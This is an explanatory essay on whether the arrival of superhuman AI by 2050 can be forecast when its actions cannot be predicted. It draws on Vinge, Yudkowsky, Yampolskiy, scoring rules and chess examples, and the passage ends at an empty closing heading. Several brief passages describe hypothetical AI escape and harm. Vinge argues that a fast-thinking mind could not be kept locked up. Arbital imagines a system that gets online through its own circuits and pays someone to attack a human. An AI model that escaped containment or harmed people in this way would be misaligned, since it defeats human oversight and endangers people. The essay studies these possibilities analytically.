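# Can superhuman intelligence by 2050 be forecast if its actions cannot be predicted?

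## What is being forecast: arrival, actions and outcomes

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. No such machine exists as of December 2026. Researchers and writers have been predicting when one will arrive since the 1960s, and many current predictions fall before 2050. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a news article from November, reported experts' view that it may arrive as early as 2027. For nearly as long as people have made these predictions, others have doubted that anyone can foresee what a mind much cleverer than ours would do. Some conclude from this that the predicted dates are meaningless.

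Written out, their argument is short:

1. Nobody can anticipate the choices of a superhuman system.
2. To forecast something, one must anticipate it.
3. So nobody can forecast "superhuman intelligence by 2050".

It may well be impossible to predict what a superhuman system will choose to do. But forecasting such a system could also mean predicting when it will exist or what its actions will lead to, and people often know a lot about one of these three things and very little about the others.

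### Three kinds of forecast

An arrival forecast gives, for each year, the probability that superhuman intelligence exists by then. Such a forecast can be made without predicting what that intelligence will do, just as a midwife can say with some confidence that a baby will be born within a few weeks of its due date without knowing what the child will do as an adult.

An action forecast predicts the particular choices a system will make, and an outcome forecast predicts the result of those choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrates both in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* with a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor can only guess whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but is sure even before getting in that it will end up at the airport. A commenter on the essay gives another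 example. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows what the temperature of the room will be, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

The visitor is confident because they know where the friend is trying to go and that the friend can drive. Without knowing the destination, the visitor could predict the outcome no better than the turns. It is far from settled that anyone will know what a superhuman system is trying to do, but people still forecast outcomes for such systems. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Someone could hold that view without being able to name any of the steps leading to that outcome.

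Forecasting when a system will arrive does not generally require predicting its choices, just as a midwife can estimate when a child will be born without predicting the child's choices. The argument that unforeseeable choices make the arrival date unforeseeable wrongly assumes otherwise. A machine that does not yet exist makes no choices, and its arrival depends on chips, money, research, and the decisions of governments and companies, all of which come before it.

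The extra premise does have some merit in two cases, though. One is research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company, then all of the AI research, and only then reaches superintelligence. On that path, machines already better than any human researcher do the last part of the work. A forecaster doesn't need to guess which experiments they will run, but does need to estimate how fast they will make progress, so the arrival forecast includes an outcome forecast.

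The other is the meaning of "arrive". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND separate three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people deploy it in widely used products; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. The gaps can be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. But Sarma and colleagues point out that sufficiently capable systems might hasten their own deployment, in which case the second and third dates would depend on the systems' own actions. The puzzle is therefore a stronger objection to the forecast "superhuman intelligence will have remade the economy by 2050" than to "superhuman intelligence will exist by 2050".

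Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a related conflict. Some enthusiasts held that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Others held that only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky argued that the strong forms of these claims tend to contradict each other. His example is someone who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. But a person can consistently use a curve to predict when AI will arrive and believe that what follows is unpredictable. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Yudkowsky names as the advocate of unpredictability, also forecast the arrival. In *Technological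 Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected it between 2005 and 2030.

AI researchers also seem comfortable forecasting AI's arrival while expecting some of its actions to be surprising. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Of those who answered questions about the AI systems of 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans. The same survey collected forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones. This is only evidence about what researchers believe, and a large group can be confused, but these two beliefs are consistent.

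### Superhuman intelligence, AGI and HLMI

Definitions of superhuman intelligence usually start from the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

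Good also treated arrival, actions and outcome separately. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The predicted date was wrong, but surprising choices by an ultraintelligent machine can't have caused the error, because no such machine existed.

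Taken literally, "all the intellectual activities" means that a machine fails the test if one person still beats it at one activity. Most later definitions relax the "all". The AI Futures Project also tries to quantify "far". It defines superintelligence as exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional. This definition is helpful, but most fields have no unit for measuring that margin.

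Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superhuman intelligence. An AGI has to match skilled humans across most intellectual work, though usage varies widely. Sarma and colleagues call AGI a family of related concepts and mostly use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions in their collection are based on autonomy, scientific discovery or the ability to automate AI research.

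High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys, has more than one definition. Grace and colleagues told respondents that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no mention of price or physical work. The median date is 2030 in that forecast and 2047 in the survey by Grace and colleagues. These dates are for different events, but the definitions can't be assumed to explain the whole seventeen-year gap, because different people answered at different times.

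AI could match people years before it far surpasses them. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent, assuming HLMI had arrived, gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later and a 60% chance after thirty years. Even odds of HLMI by 2047 therefore do not imply even odds of superintelligence by 2050. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects a faster transition. He gives a 60% chance that less than three years will separate fully automated coding from superintelligence, which leaves 40% for a longer gap or no superintelligence at all.

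A machine could be superintelligent without qualifying as HLMI, so HLMI is not simply a stage between AGI and superintelligence. A machine that outthinks every living scientist would fail the HLMI test if it cost more to run than the scientists' salaries, or if no robot could wire a house. Machines that were slightly better and cheaper than people at every task would pass the test without far surpassing anyone.

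All of these thresholds would be easiest to date if AI improved evenly across all abilities, but it has not. By December 2026 AI outdoes experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, and remains weaker than them in others. Sarma and colleagues cite a test that divides human cognition into ten domains. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57% of the way to AGI overall, with critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory. Ability also varies within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on the standard set of tasks from the evaluation group METR. The author had expected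 a factor of about four. If a threshold requires every ability, its date is the date of the slowest one. If it requires "nearly every" ability, the date depends on which missing abilities the forecaster is willing to ignore, so two people who agree about the future of each skill could still name years a decade apart.

### What "by 2050" means

Once superhuman intelligence has a fixed definition, a forecast of its arrival is a curve that gives, for each year *t*, the probability *F*(*t*) that it has arrived by the end of that year. The curve never falls, because the probability is cumulative, and it need not reach 100%, because superhuman intelligence may never arrive. The probability of arrival by 2050 is one point on the curve, *F*(2050). The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

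Lifland, for example, gives fully automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. Reporting this as "Lifland predicts 2032" would omit the 40% chance that it arrives between then and 2085, and the 10% chance that it arrives later or never. These three points show only that the probability of arrival by 2050 is between 50% and 90%.

In the surveys that Grace and colleagues ran, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how to turn these answers into a curve for the whole group by fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregating the distributions. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's answers and took the mean of the distributions.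 Both steps require judgement, so the published curve depends partly on the analysts' choices.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked for dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their 50% figure for 2047 is therefore the chance of HLMI by then given no such disruption. An unconditional forecast also needs estimates of how likely disruption is and how it would change the chance of HLMI. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that science continues undisturbed, and that a war or a ban would cut the chance of HLMI by 2047 to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

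How can one tell whether a probability was any good? Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. For a single forecast there is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% earns:

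- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes *p* but announces *q*, they should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Overstating or understating their confidence therefore makes their score worse on average.

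A common alternative scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this method has the advantage of giving a forecast about two matters the same total whether it is scored as one question or two. The logarithmic method also penalizes mistaken certainty more heavily than the Brier score, since someone who gives no chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

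Neither rule can be applied to a forecast that says only that something "may" happen. Croxton reported a claim that superintelligence may arrive next year, which is compatible with a probability of 2% or of 60%. Even a precise probability for 2050 can be checked only once, decades from now, which is too few times and too late to establish anyone's calibration. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Until then, evidence about which forecasters to trust has to come from questions that resolve sooner.

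### Where the disagreements lie

People who argue about 2050 disagree about what can be forecast and how. Those who follow Vinge argue that because the machine's choices are unforeseeable, so is everything after its arrival. Yudkowsky agrees about the choices but not about the results. One can be unsure of a smarter agent's next move and still be confident that it will reach its goal, a condition known as Vingean uncertainty. Forecasters who project measured trends, such as the AI Futures Project, think that arrival has measurable causes, such as computing power and the length of task an AI can finish. Proponents of brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, have in mind a different route with its own timetable. Others prefer to pool opinions, through surveys of researchers or through tournaments that include superforecasters,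 people with a proven record of accuracy in such contests. Some sceptics think the date itself cannot be forecast, for reasons unrelated to the machine's intelligence: nothing like it has happened before, and nobody knows which discoveries are still missing. All of these groups have to account for sixty years of earlier forecasts, including Good's.

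## The argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity. He says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first wrote about it in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. Later writers mostly argue with *Technological Singularity*, a talk he gave in 1993 at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

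Vinge argued that an animal species adapts to a new problem about as fast as natural selection allows, because the only test of a new trait is whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He concluded that machines able to run such mental trials even faster would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

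That might only mean that a lot would happen quickly. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes another comparison, which Vinge used to argue that what happened would also be unintelligible. If someone brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine, they could explain the modern world to him in a day or two. A goldfish on the same tour would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would put people in the goldfish's position, whereas technological change so far has put them in Twain's.

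Vinge believed that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had run into the problem first. They had once placed galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something in the near future that they could not describe. Vinge called this "an opaque wall across the future". He admitted in notes added to the essay in 2003 that novelists had tricks for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots.

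The wall is good evidence that a smarter mind's actions are hard to predict, but novelists have an unusual need to know what a character says and does next, because they have to write scenes. Nobody can write convincing dialogue for a mind much cleverer than their own. A novelist who can't write the dialogue may still have a firm opinion about who would win the war in the story, or which decade it should be set in.

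### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. One, weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind running very fast. He argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would surely find a way out. At that ratio, the prisoner would have nearly two years of thinking time for every minute the jailers had.

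Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought, and Vinge conceded that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain a single human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to predict because people would not have time to follow its reasoning. But it would reason as people do, so someone with a transcript and enough time could explain every decision afterwards. Extra time would not help people understand a strongly superhuman mind, just as it does not help the dog in Vinge's example. The goldfish comparison therefore requires a strongly superhuman mind, and Vinge gives little evidence that one is possible. The dog example shows that speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another, but not that there is a kind of mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond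 dogs.

Critics pressed this point in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organised a written debate about the essay. Vinge replied that people he had talked to earlier had mostly doubted that machines could equal humans at all, whereas these critics mostly objected to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. If so, humans could understand something of a superhuman mind, while a goldfish cannot understand a human one. Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuitions. He also described a kind of superhuman he had come to find more plausible. Its conscious, deciding part would not be much deeper than a person, but it could draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

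In 1998, Vinge was prepared to defend only the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Robin Hanson (1998) replied in a post to the Extropians mailing list that this was hard to object to, and that the central issue was now timing. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world might come within a billion years. But Vinge was claiming that the machines would appear within a few decades and transform the world a few years later, and Hanson wanted an argument for those dates. Neither of them treated the strangeness of superhuman minds as ruling out such an argument.

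Vinge later put the claim more strongly. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the Singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". A year later he told David Orban that he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past it. In the same interview, which Orban (2024) published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled talking with the roboticist Hans Moravec at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand what was going on the whole way. Vinge granted that if people became smarter themselves during the transition, his claim about unintelligibility might be moot. How predictable a mind is depends on who is predicting it, and people in 2050 may have better minds or tools than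 people in 1993 did.

### Vinge's date

Vinge nevertheless forecast when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. Because computer hardware was improving steadily, he expected it within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same forecast for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. It did not happen before 2005, and as of December 2026 the end of 2030 is four years away.

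Vinge's forecast is less precise than it seems. He attached no probability to "surprised", and he was dating a broader event than the arrival of a superhuman machine. He would also have counted a computer network and its users that together became a superhuman intelligence, people so closely linked to computers that they were in effect superhuman, or humans with biologically improved brains.

But Vinge explained what could prove him wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the processing power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believe, which could leave machines short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. By 2003 he thought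 software was the stronger objection. He stated it as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software.

In 1998, Vinge also suggested watching how engineers built large systems. If they kept using conventional, deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that acquire their abilities through training, which is much closer to the methods he saw as a hopeful sign.

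Anyone can check chip speeds and programming methods without understanding a superhuman mind. Vinge saw no conflict between forecasting when such a mind will arrive and being unable to predict what happens afterward. He may have been wrong about that, but anyone who cites him to reject every forecast date needs an argument he did not give.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Comparisons with goldfish and dogs can only suggest that a superhuman mind would be unpredictable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to prove it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even when we know what its final goals are. The proof is by contradiction:

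1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and doing it.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

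Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Knowing that its goal is to checkmate the opponent isn't enough to predict which piece it will move.

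This argument is much better than the goldfish argument. It doesn't depend on how the system works or on whether humans could understand it after a patient explanation. It also applies to weak superhumanity if predictions have to arrive in time to be useful. Yampolskiy adds that engineers have already been in this position with narrow systems. The developers of Deep Blue, the quiz-playing program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero could predict that their programs would try to win, but not what they would decide at each turn.

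### How much surprise?

Yampolskiy proposes measuring a system's unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something. The measure comes from research on attention. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average.

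For an observer who is weighing up a list of hypotheses *M* and then sees data *D*, the surprise is

*S* = Σ *P*(*M*|*D*) × log₂ [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)]

where *P*(*M*) is the probability of a hypothesis beforehand, *P*(*M*|*D*) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". A hypothesis whose probability doubles contributes one wow, weighted by its new probability.

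Suppose a spectator gives even odds that an unfamiliar chess program is strong or weak. The program then sacrifices its queen. The spectator thinks that a strong program would do so in 3% of such positions and a weak one in 1%. The probability that the program is strong rises to 75%, and the surprise is

0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.19 wows.

If the spectator had thought that strong and weak programs would each make the sacrifice 1% of the time, the surprise would have been zero, even though the move was improbable. Itti and Baldi intend this result. In their theory, an event that is improbable under every hypothesis is an outlier, but the observer learns nothing from it about which hypothesis is right.

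That makes the measure awkward for Yampolskiy's purpose. Someone who is already certain that a program is brilliant might fail to guess any of its moves and still not change their mind about it. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case, taken from Itti and Baldi. When a television suddenly shows static, the viewer is very surprised, because the static means that something has broken. A minute later the viewer expects static and is no longer surprised, although nobody can predict the next state of any pixel.

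The formula does capture the unpredictability of actions if the hypotheses are about the next action. A spectator who thinks that 32 moves are equally likely gets log₂ 32 = 5 wows from seeing any one of them. If that spectator was 99% sure that the program would win, and is still 99% sure after the move, the same move gives zero wows about the result. How unpredictable a superhuman AI is therefore depends on which question the observer is trying to answer.

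### What the proof leaves open

The proof refutes the supposition that a person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, so it shows only that the person will get at least one wrong. They could still get most of them right. For example, a beginner can predict a chess program's move with certainty when it has only one legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than random, and says only that there is a general limit to how good they can get.

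If a person mispredicted only a system's trivial decisions, they could copy the important ones and do about as well as the system. So their errors must include enough important decisions to account for the system's superiority. They could still predict most decisions correctly. As an invented example, someone who guesses each of a program's moves with 95% accuracy, independently, has about a 13% chance of guessing every move in a forty-move game (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), and would still lose to the program.

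People can also predict what kind of thing a system will do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length essay on AI policy, notes that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict but will generally do nothing except play chess. Such predictions get harder as systems become more general, and a superhuman system would be general by definition.

The proof concerns a person working without help. Someone with a second Deep Blue, set up identically, could use it to predict the first one's next move without being good at chess. An exact copy of a superintelligence could be used the same way, but it would be as dangerous as the original and would give advance warning only if it ran faster. Many AI systems also have some randomness in their outputs, so the copy might choose differently. A forecaster in 2026 cannot use this method, because there is no superintelligence to copy yet.

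Yampolskiy cites two ideas from computer science that seem to rule out the remaining ways of predicting a smarter mind. Rice's theorem implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. But both ideas apply to programs with no intelligence, so neither is a reason to think that smarter systems are less predictable. They also don't prevent prediction in outline. Yampolskiy himself quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who predicted the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems while ignoring the small-scale details.

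Recognising a good decision is often easier than finding it. A club player who would never have found a grandmaster's sacrifice can usually see why it works three moves later. This is consistent with the proof, because recognising a good move after it has been played doesn't enable anyone to find it beforehand.

The proof does not extend to outcomes and dates. Step 2 works because anyone who can predict a decision can make the same decision. Someone who knew in 1990 that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997 would not have played chess any better for knowing it, and neither would someone who knew on the morning of a game that Deep Blue would win. Supposing that an ordinary person knows such things leads to no contradiction, so the proof does not rule it out. Yampolskiy also thinks people may learn to predict outcomes "with some statistical certainty" while the steps remain hidden,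 a combination called Vingean uncertainty.

### Unpredictable without being smarter

A system can be unpredictable without being smarter than the people watching it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the term "cognitive uncontainability" for any case where a human mind cannot conceive of all the options a system might use. The classic case is a smarter system. But Arbital also describes a system that is less competent than a human overall and searches among options that humans have difficulty handling, and it suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI can be seen this way. For example, a program that tests millions of random shapes for a radio antenna might settle on a bent tangle of wire that no engineer would have drawn, even though the program can do nothing else that an engineer does.

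Unexpected behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a system is superhuman. It is also a weak reason to think that the arrival of such a system cannot be forecast. Researchers have long worked with programs whose individual results they could not foresee, and they have still estimated when better programs would arrive.

A gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee surprise. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but noughts and crosses is a counterexample. The game has so few positions that a human who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw, however clever the opponent is. Arbital warns, though, that the opponent may have options outside the game. The computer playing it is part of the real world, and a clever enough system might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay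 a bystander to punch the human player.

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, a system uses facts that people don't know to find solutions that people wouldn't recognise as solutions even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century. They would understand cooling a house by running cool river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't see why the machine in the sketch should cool anything, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

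People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as people today but lacked the knowledge. They resemble Mark Twain more than the goldfish, because they could have understood what the machine was for once someone had explained it or switched it on. Even if Hanson is right that humans could follow an explanation of almost anything, they might still fail to predict it.

How unpredictable a smarter mind would be depends on how well people understand the domain. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and has produced many surprises, so a superhuman system might well find ways to influence people that nobody has thought of. Chemistry is better understood, so it seems safe to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Physical laws can therefore rule out some actions even when nobody can list the ones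 that remain.

### What survives

The argument is right that no unaided person can list in advance everything a superhuman system will do, and that the list would omit some of the most important decisions. Engineers would therefore have to approve the system's design without a complete list of its future actions to check for safety. Yampolskiy also concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe, which doesn't follow from the proof alone. Someone can know that every move a chess program makes will be legal without knowing what the moves will be. Whether anyone could establish a comparable guarantee for a superhuman system is a separate question.

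The argument weakens detailed forecasts about 2050. A scenario in which a superintelligence invents one named technology, then a second, and uses them in a certain order deserves very little confidence. The claim that such a system will exist by 2050 is largely unaffected, except where it depends on estimating the speed of research feedback. The philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge is a more direct objection to forecasting the date, and it would apply even if every researcher between now and 2050 were human.

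## The view that outcomes can be predicted when moves cannot

If Yampolskiy's proof is right, nobody can foresee every decision of a smarter agent, but people may still be able to foresee where those decisions lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that they often can, and that it gets easier as the agent becomes more capable. As a weak chess player faces stronger opponents, the player becomes less sure of the opponents' next moves and more sure of losing. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge, but it is inconsistent with his view that an opaque wall hides the future, because the weak player can predict the game's likely result.

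Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, lists in *Expected Creative Surprises* what he could predict about a game against Garry Kasparov. Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn. He won't make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. He probably won't leave his queen where Yudkowsky can take it, though a queen sacrifice might have a point that a weak player can't see. Yudkowsky also predicts that Kasparov will win. This covers a vast number of final positions, none of which Yudkowsky could describe beforehand, but a draw or a loss would prove it false.

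In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky adds that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because in both cases he can only look for the best move himself. The difference is that he gives Kasparov a better chance of winning. Once an opponent is far better than the observer, further improvement raises the observer's confidence about the result but doesn't change the observer's guesses about moves. So it isn't quite true that moves become ever harder to predict as the opponent improves.

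Someone who can't guess the moves can still be well calibrated about them. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, anyone can give each one a probability of 1/37 and be calibrated, because exactly one of the 37 will happen. This forecast lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to what turns out to be true. Yudkowsky compares two people who take a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of every answer and gets nine right, and the other is 80% sure and gets eight right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first, who knew more, has a lower and therefore better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16. A novice watching Kasparov has little discrimination about his moves but a great deal about who will win.

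### An opponent who moves at random

Unpredictable moves alone are no reason to expect a win. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every chess position, the probability he would give to each move Kasparov might make, and then having a computer pick its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move in any position would be the same for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

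A simplified, invented game shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that each turn offers two moves, one sound and one losing, and that a novice can pick out the sound one 90% of the time. A master always plays the sound move, so the novice expects the master to play the novice's favourite with probability 0.9. The random imitator also plays the favourite with probability 0.9. But the imitator plays a sound move only if it picks the favourite when the favourite is sound, or the other move when the favourite is a mistake. The chance of that is

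0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Over forty turns, the imitator's chance of never playing a losing move is 0.82⁴⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. The master's chance is 1.

The master's choice, unlike the imitator's, depends on which move is sound, so the novice should react differently to the same surprise from each. If the master rejects the novice's favourite move, that move was a mistake. If the imitator rejects it, it was probably sound and the imitator has probably blundered.

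Professional Go players who watched AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, took some of its moves for errors. In notes published by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky argues that they should have concluded that the moves were better than they looked. This is good advice only if there is already strong evidence that the program plays well. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that a player can't predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random either, but in that case each surprise makes the player more confident of winning rather than losing. So a surprising move tends to strengthen whatever the observer already believed about the opponent.

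People can hold the same beliefs about every move by Kasparov and the imitator but expect different results, because they estimate the result separately, mostly from the player's record. In principle, they could calculate the probability of a win by multiplying the probabilities of the moves in each possible game, then adding up the totals for the games that end in a win. Someone who did this would have to forecast the two players' moves differently to expect different results, but nobody can do it because there are far too many possible games. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a stronger player as one who knows more truths about what follows from the rules of chess. In this view, the opponent learns one of those truths when such a player makes a surprising move.

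In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that an outcome can be predictable when the individual steps are not, even without intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the chance that 100 tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads is about 96%. Unlike coins, however, a capable agent can correct for disturbances, so a forecast about it can hold where a forecast about an average would fail. If the first 20 tosses all come up heads, the expected total rises from 50 to 60, because later tosses do not compensate. If a driver on the way to the airport finds a road closed, he takes another road, and the passenger still expects to arrive.

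### The numbers for a chess engine

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns a difference in strength into a forecast. A player rated *d* points below the opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player 750 points below an engine, 10^(750/400) is about 75, so *E* is about 1/76, or 1.3%. That might mean two or three draws in a hundred games and no wins. A gap of 750 points is roughly what separates the best human players from the best engines, although their ratings come from different pools of games and the comparison is inexact.

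Suppose a forecaster has a 50% chance of correctly guessing each of the engine's moves, which is generous for a weak player. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But the same forecaster can be at least 97% sure that the engine will win.

Results are easier to predict than moves partly because a game has only three possible results but an enormous number of possible move sequences. A person who knew nothing about either player would still guess the result correctly about a third of the time. But knowing the players' ratings raises that to 97%, while it barely helps predict the moves.

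How predictable the result is also depends on the gap in ability. The weaker player's expected score is 0.3% with a gap of 1,000 points, 9% with a gap of 400, and 50% between equals. When a machine is about as good as its opponent, neither its moves nor its results are predictable. Vingean uncertainty is therefore more useful for a system far beyond human ability than for one that has only just caught up.

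### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses. A reader of the entry objected that a person could, in principle, learn Deep Blue's next move by doing all its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). At one position per second, without sleep, a person would need about 570 years. The reader is right that the principle needs a limit on time or on help from machines, but every real forecast has such a limit.

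The principle also applies to an AI that designs a smarter successor. Like Deep Blue's programmers, it couldn't list the actions its design would take, so it would have to rely on understanding how the design chooses them. In the mathematical theory of agents that build successors, this corresponds to mentioning the successor's actions only in general statements. For example, a builder might try to prove that the successor checks that every action meets a certain standard before taking it.

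### From games to the world

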